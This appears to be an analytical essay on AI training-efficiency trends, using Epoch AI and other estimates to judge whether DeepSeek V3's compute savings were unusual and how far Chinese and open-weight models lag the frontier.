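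The Epoch Capabilities Index, an outside comparison, combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score, adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI gives the original Sonnet 130, the October version 134 and a March 2025 update of V3 136.5. The uncertainty ranges for the October Sonnet and the updated V3 overlap almost completely. DeepSeek had three more months to improve the updated V3, but Epoch AI lists it with the same training compute as the first version. These benchmark scores give little sign that V3's pretraining produced a model worse by a factor of two.

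| Yearly fall in cost | Time between training runs | V3's quality | Normal saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12 months | worse by a factor of 2 | 8x |
| 4x | 7–10 months | worse by a factor of 2 | 4.5–6.3x |
| 3.1x | 7–10 months | worse by a factor of 2 | 3.9–5.1x |
| 4x | 7–10 months | equal | 2.2–3.2x |
| 3.1x | 7–10 months | equal | 1.9–2.6x |

Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Sonnet's training compute is 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times V3's. At V3's cost per operation, that much compute would cost about $44 million, which fits Amodei's "few $10M's". An eightfold saving is well above the normal range in the last two rows and modestly above it in the second and third. At Amodei's trend of fourfold a year, a saving that large would take 18 months, so if the models were equally good, DeepSeek was 8 to 11 months ahead of the trend. "On-trend at best" is therefore too dismissive, although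 nothing here suggests the saving was unprecedented.

### How fast costs normally fall

Other researchers have tried to measure the rate that Amodei guessed. Epoch AI reviewed their estimates, which include these:

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 3x | 2–40x |
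| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6x | 2–50x |
| Scher, 2025 | mostly pretraining, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x | 2–200x |
| Epoch AI's overall guess | all training | 10x | 2–50x |

The most widely quoted rate, threefold, comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model that relates a language model's performance to its size, training data and date. They left out everything after pretraining, and their data end before the period in question.

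The highest rates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of a series of scores, he proceeded as follows:

1. He found the first model in his data to reach the score.
2. He picked out each later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
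3. He fitted a line through these models, with the logarithm of compute on one axis and the release date on the other. The slope gives the yearly fall.

The median slope is 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better data is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. His best guess for the coming year was 20-fold.

Scher calls this catch-up progress, to distinguish it from the rate at which better methods raise the frontier. Catching up should be faster, because a follower can copy the leaders and distil their models. DeepSeek was following the American labs, so Scher's rate is in principle the right one for judging V3. But it probably overstates the progress of recent models, because developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks, and reasoning models raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer, which Scher does not count. V3 gained less from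 this extra computation than the reasoning models in his data.

Scher's lines also rest on few models, and their slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band of scores with about a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute. xAI had used far more compute than the task required and, as Scher points out, the field did not make a tenfold advance in a week.

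The statistical models have a different weakness, because they assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. If the labs with the best methods tend to have the least compute, the models exaggerate progress, because they attribute the strong results of small training runs to the date instead of the lab. Parker Whitfill, a co-author of one of the other estimates, showed that this error could be large enough that the true rate is as much as nine times lower than Ho and colleagues found. If the labs with the best methods also have the most compute, the models understate progress.

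Epoch AI concludes that costs fall "several times per year" and warns against trusting any exact figure. A test of V3 therefore has to use a range of rates.

### V3 against the trend

V3 used 11.6 times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. The time a saving normally takes is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. If efficiency triples each year, an 11.6-fold saving takes ln 11.6 / ln 3 ≈ 2.2 years, or 27 months. The table shows how long V3's saving over each of three models would normally take. V3 roughly matched or beat all three on benchmarks.

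| Normal yearly fall | Llama 3.1 405B: 11.6x, 5 months earlier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 8x, 6 months earlier | Qwen2.5 72B: 2.4x, 3 months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 27 months | 23 months | 10 months |
| 10x | 13 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 16x | 11 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| 60x | 7 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Compared with Llama, V3 was 22 months ahead of a trend of threefold efficiency gains a year and 2 months ahead of a 60-fold trend. Efficiency would have to improve about 360-fold a year to produce a saving that large in five months.

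But Llama is a poor baseline because Meta, like xAI with Grok 3, used far more compute than it needed. Qwen2.5 72B, a much more efficient dense model released three months before V3, is a better baseline. Measured from Qwen, V3 was 7 months ahead of the threefold trend, 2 months ahead of the tenfold trend, and level with the fastest trend. That comparison somewhat understates V3's gain, because V3 was also the better model.

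A commenter on Scher's post raised the same objection, arguing that Llama and Grok 3 had made his rates too high. When Scher repeated the analysis without those models, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold a year, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. One inefficient model hardly affects a median over many lines, though it can completely change a comparison between two models.

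Within months, a second Chinese company, Alibaba, made a saving about as large as DeepSeek's, and it caused no alarm on the stock market. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5 72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. Part of that gain came from reasoning, but the two models were also close in ability after pretraining alone. Like DeepSeek, Alibaba had moved from a dense design to a mixture of experts, and by then it could learn from V3.

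In well under a year, later models beat the compute savings that had made DeepSeek's V3 and R1 famous. Scher's trend lines for the compute needed to reach scores of 30, 35 and 40 begin on the release dates of V3 and R1 and fall 17-fold to 26-fold a year. On those fitted lines, a lab could reach the same scores by September 2025 with six to eight times less compute than DeepSeek had used. Some of the later models probably learned from DeepSeek's outputs, so not all of the reduction came from new techniques.

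A normal rate near Epoch AI's tenfold guess seems fairest for judging V3. A rate of 16-fold or more is too broad because it includes gains from reasoning and heavy use of stronger models' outputs, while the threefold rate leaves out the improvements in data that V3 did have. At a rate near tenfold, with Sonnet or Qwen as the baseline, DeepSeek was two to five months ahead of the field.

The normal pace is much slower if we count only changes to the model's design and training algorithm. Byrnes estimates that, excluding the transformer and the correction to how labs split compute between parameters and text, these changes have improved efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. DeepSeek's small experts improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.35 over an older mixture of experts, which would be roughly 14 months of such progress from one paper. By that standard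 DeepSeek's research was unusually productive, although it contributed only modestly to the total saving.

### The lag behind the frontier

DeepSeek's models never became the most capable in the world. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, American labs built every model that set a new high on its index. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 on the index, between two OpenAI reasoning models that were already out, o1-mini (137) and o1 (143).

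The frontier began advancing faster a few months before R1's release in January 2025. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The rise has been steady since then, with no visible change after R1's release.

OpenAI's first reasoning models are the closest thing to a jump in these data. In June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, and 12 weeks later o1-mini scored 136.6. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months, or between 6 and 16 months given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score. The gain came from a rich lab, and DeepSeek then showed how cheaply others could follow.

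Since 2025 several groups have estimated how far behind the followers are:

| Who is behind | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 3–6 months | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
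| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01, from Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis's index |

The two figures for open-weight models come from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a slightly longer lag for open models of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag has probably shrunk since DeepSeek's breakthrough year, but open models are still behind.

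The two estimates for V4 differ because they use different tests. DeepSeek's report on V4 says the model trails the frontier by three to six months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro appeared to match models that were two months old.

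In CAISI's evaluation, V4-Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more on private tests than on a public one. On GPQA, which is public, V4-Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that are mostly kept private, they were 46 and 79. A developer can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private tests are better evidence of general ability. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to show an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA.

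Gaps measured in per cent look much smaller. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

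These percentages are a poor measure of time or ability, because they depend on how hard the test is. On CAISI's figures, GPT-5.5 beats V4-Pro by 7 per cent on GPQA and by 77 per cent on PortBench. When the best models approach full marks, the percentage gap has to shrink, even if the leader is still increasing its lead on harder work.

Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a web design test in which Kimi beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In another test, Kimi took full control of a target program in none of 41 cases, while the leading models succeeded in 20. Kimi was at the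 frontier in web design but far behind it in cyber capabilities.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) shows that the measured lag depends as much on the index as on the field. Kimi trailed by about five months on Epoch AI's index but by less than two on Artificial Analysis's, where tasks for agents and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the score.

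He also distinguishes two kinds of lag. The figures in the table all measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. The other kind is how long the follower will need to match today's leader. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at about 161 on Epoch AI's index. Extending the trend for Chinese models, he expects them to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. The forecast could easily be wrong, but it shows how a follower that is five months behind by the first measure can be much further behind by the second.

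### What a rich lab would gain from DeepSeek's methods

If V3's methods had been unknown to a lab with ten times the compute, that lab could have applied them to a much larger run and perhaps moved well ahead of every other lab. In its analysis of the compute gap, Epoch AI treats both labs as benefiting from such a gain by the same proportion. To judge how large the jump would have been, we need to know how fast the leading labs were already improving.

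Researchers combine better methods and more chips in a quantity called effective compute. It is the amount of compute a lab would have needed to get the same result with older methods. Suppose a leading lab's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from more chips and threefold from better methods. The figure is only an illustration. A compute multiplier of m then takes the lab forward by

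12 × ln m / ln 12 months.

For a multiplier of 3, this is 12 × 1.10 / 2.48 ≈ 5.3 months. The table's last column assumes Epoch AI's best guess that methods improve tenfold a year, so effective compute grows 40-fold.

| Compute multiplier | Progress at 12x a year | Progress at 40x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 (small experts, for a lab that already had a mixture of experts) | 1.4 months | 1 month |
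| 3 | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| 100 | 22 months | 15 months |

A rich lab that already used a mixture of experts would therefore have gained only a few weeks from DeepSeek's best-documented technique. Meta, which used a dense design, had more to gain, but it was behind the frontier, so the technique would mostly have helped it catch up.

Even a threefold multiplier would be hard for outsiders to detect. At 14 points a year, 5.3 months of progress is about 6 points on Epoch AI's index, and the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score alone is 10 points wide. Labs also release models every few months, so progress always comes in steps.

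The example also assumes that the gain comes on top of the usual improvement. If methods normally improve threefold a year, a lab that finds one threefold gain that year, instead of the several smaller gains it would otherwise have found, is still on trend.

### What it would take to break the trend

Suppose a break from the normal pace means two years of progress in one release. If efficiency normally improves 12-fold a year, that release would need a 144-fold gain (12²). The multipliers Amodei calls "very large" are about 10-fold, or 11 months of progress. No gain in DeepSeek's own comparisons exceeds 5.5-fold.

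Several smaller gains could add up if a lab kept them secret. If it found one threefold improvement a year that its rivals neither discovered nor copied, its lead would be ninefold after two years, equivalent to 10.6 months, and 81-fold after four years, equivalent to 21 months. But rivals would have to miss every improvement for all that time. They copied most of DeepSeek's techniques within 14 months, and OpenAI's unpublished reasoning method remained exclusive for four months. Finished models are easier to keep secret. A lab that improved at an ordinary pace but released nothing for a year would appear to jump when it released its next model.

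A gain that grows with the size of the training run could be more abrupt. Epoch AI's review describes an experiment that compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between those two points, the gain grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating the results to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, though the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

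A gain of this kind helps rich labs most. If a compute-poor lab discovers one that multiplies its effective compute by 3, a lab with ten times the compute gets a multiplier of about 7.8, which is nearly ten months of progress in the 12-fold example. Once both labs use the discovery, the gap in their effective compute widens from tenfold to 26-fold.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the most valuable advances have been of this type. His team tested, on a small model, three advances that work at any scale and found a combined multiplier of about 3.5. He puts the transformer's multiplier at 10 to 50 in large models. He groups DeepSeek's most important innovations with the transformer, but his team relied on published papers to sort the larger advances and did not test a mixture of experts. DeepSeek's multiplier over dense models rose from 2.5 in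 its smaller test to 3.5 in its larger one, but the tests used very different amounts of text, so scale may not explain the rise. Some gains shrink with scale, as Muon's did in one of the studies that tested it.

Labs gained the transformer's huge advantage gradually, as their training runs grew over the years, because in 2017 nobody had the chips to use it fully. Byrnes thinks that people who estimate efficiency gains of, say, threefold a year are counting this delayed gain as a stream of new ideas. Now that the chips exist, a lab that found a design with a similar advantage could get most of the gain in one or two runs. The lab would probably have some warning, since engineers test ideas at several sizes and would see the advantage growing, but outsiders might have none.

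Byrnes expects something like this to happen eventually. He broadly agrees with Christiano that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency possible for a given kind of system, and he thinks the history of language models supports that view. But he also expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that needs little compute to train. He argues that researchers will quickly make that kind efficient too, causing a sudden rise in ability. Smooth progress along DeepSeek's cost curve is no evidence against this, because the curve only covers improvements to the kind of model that labs already build.
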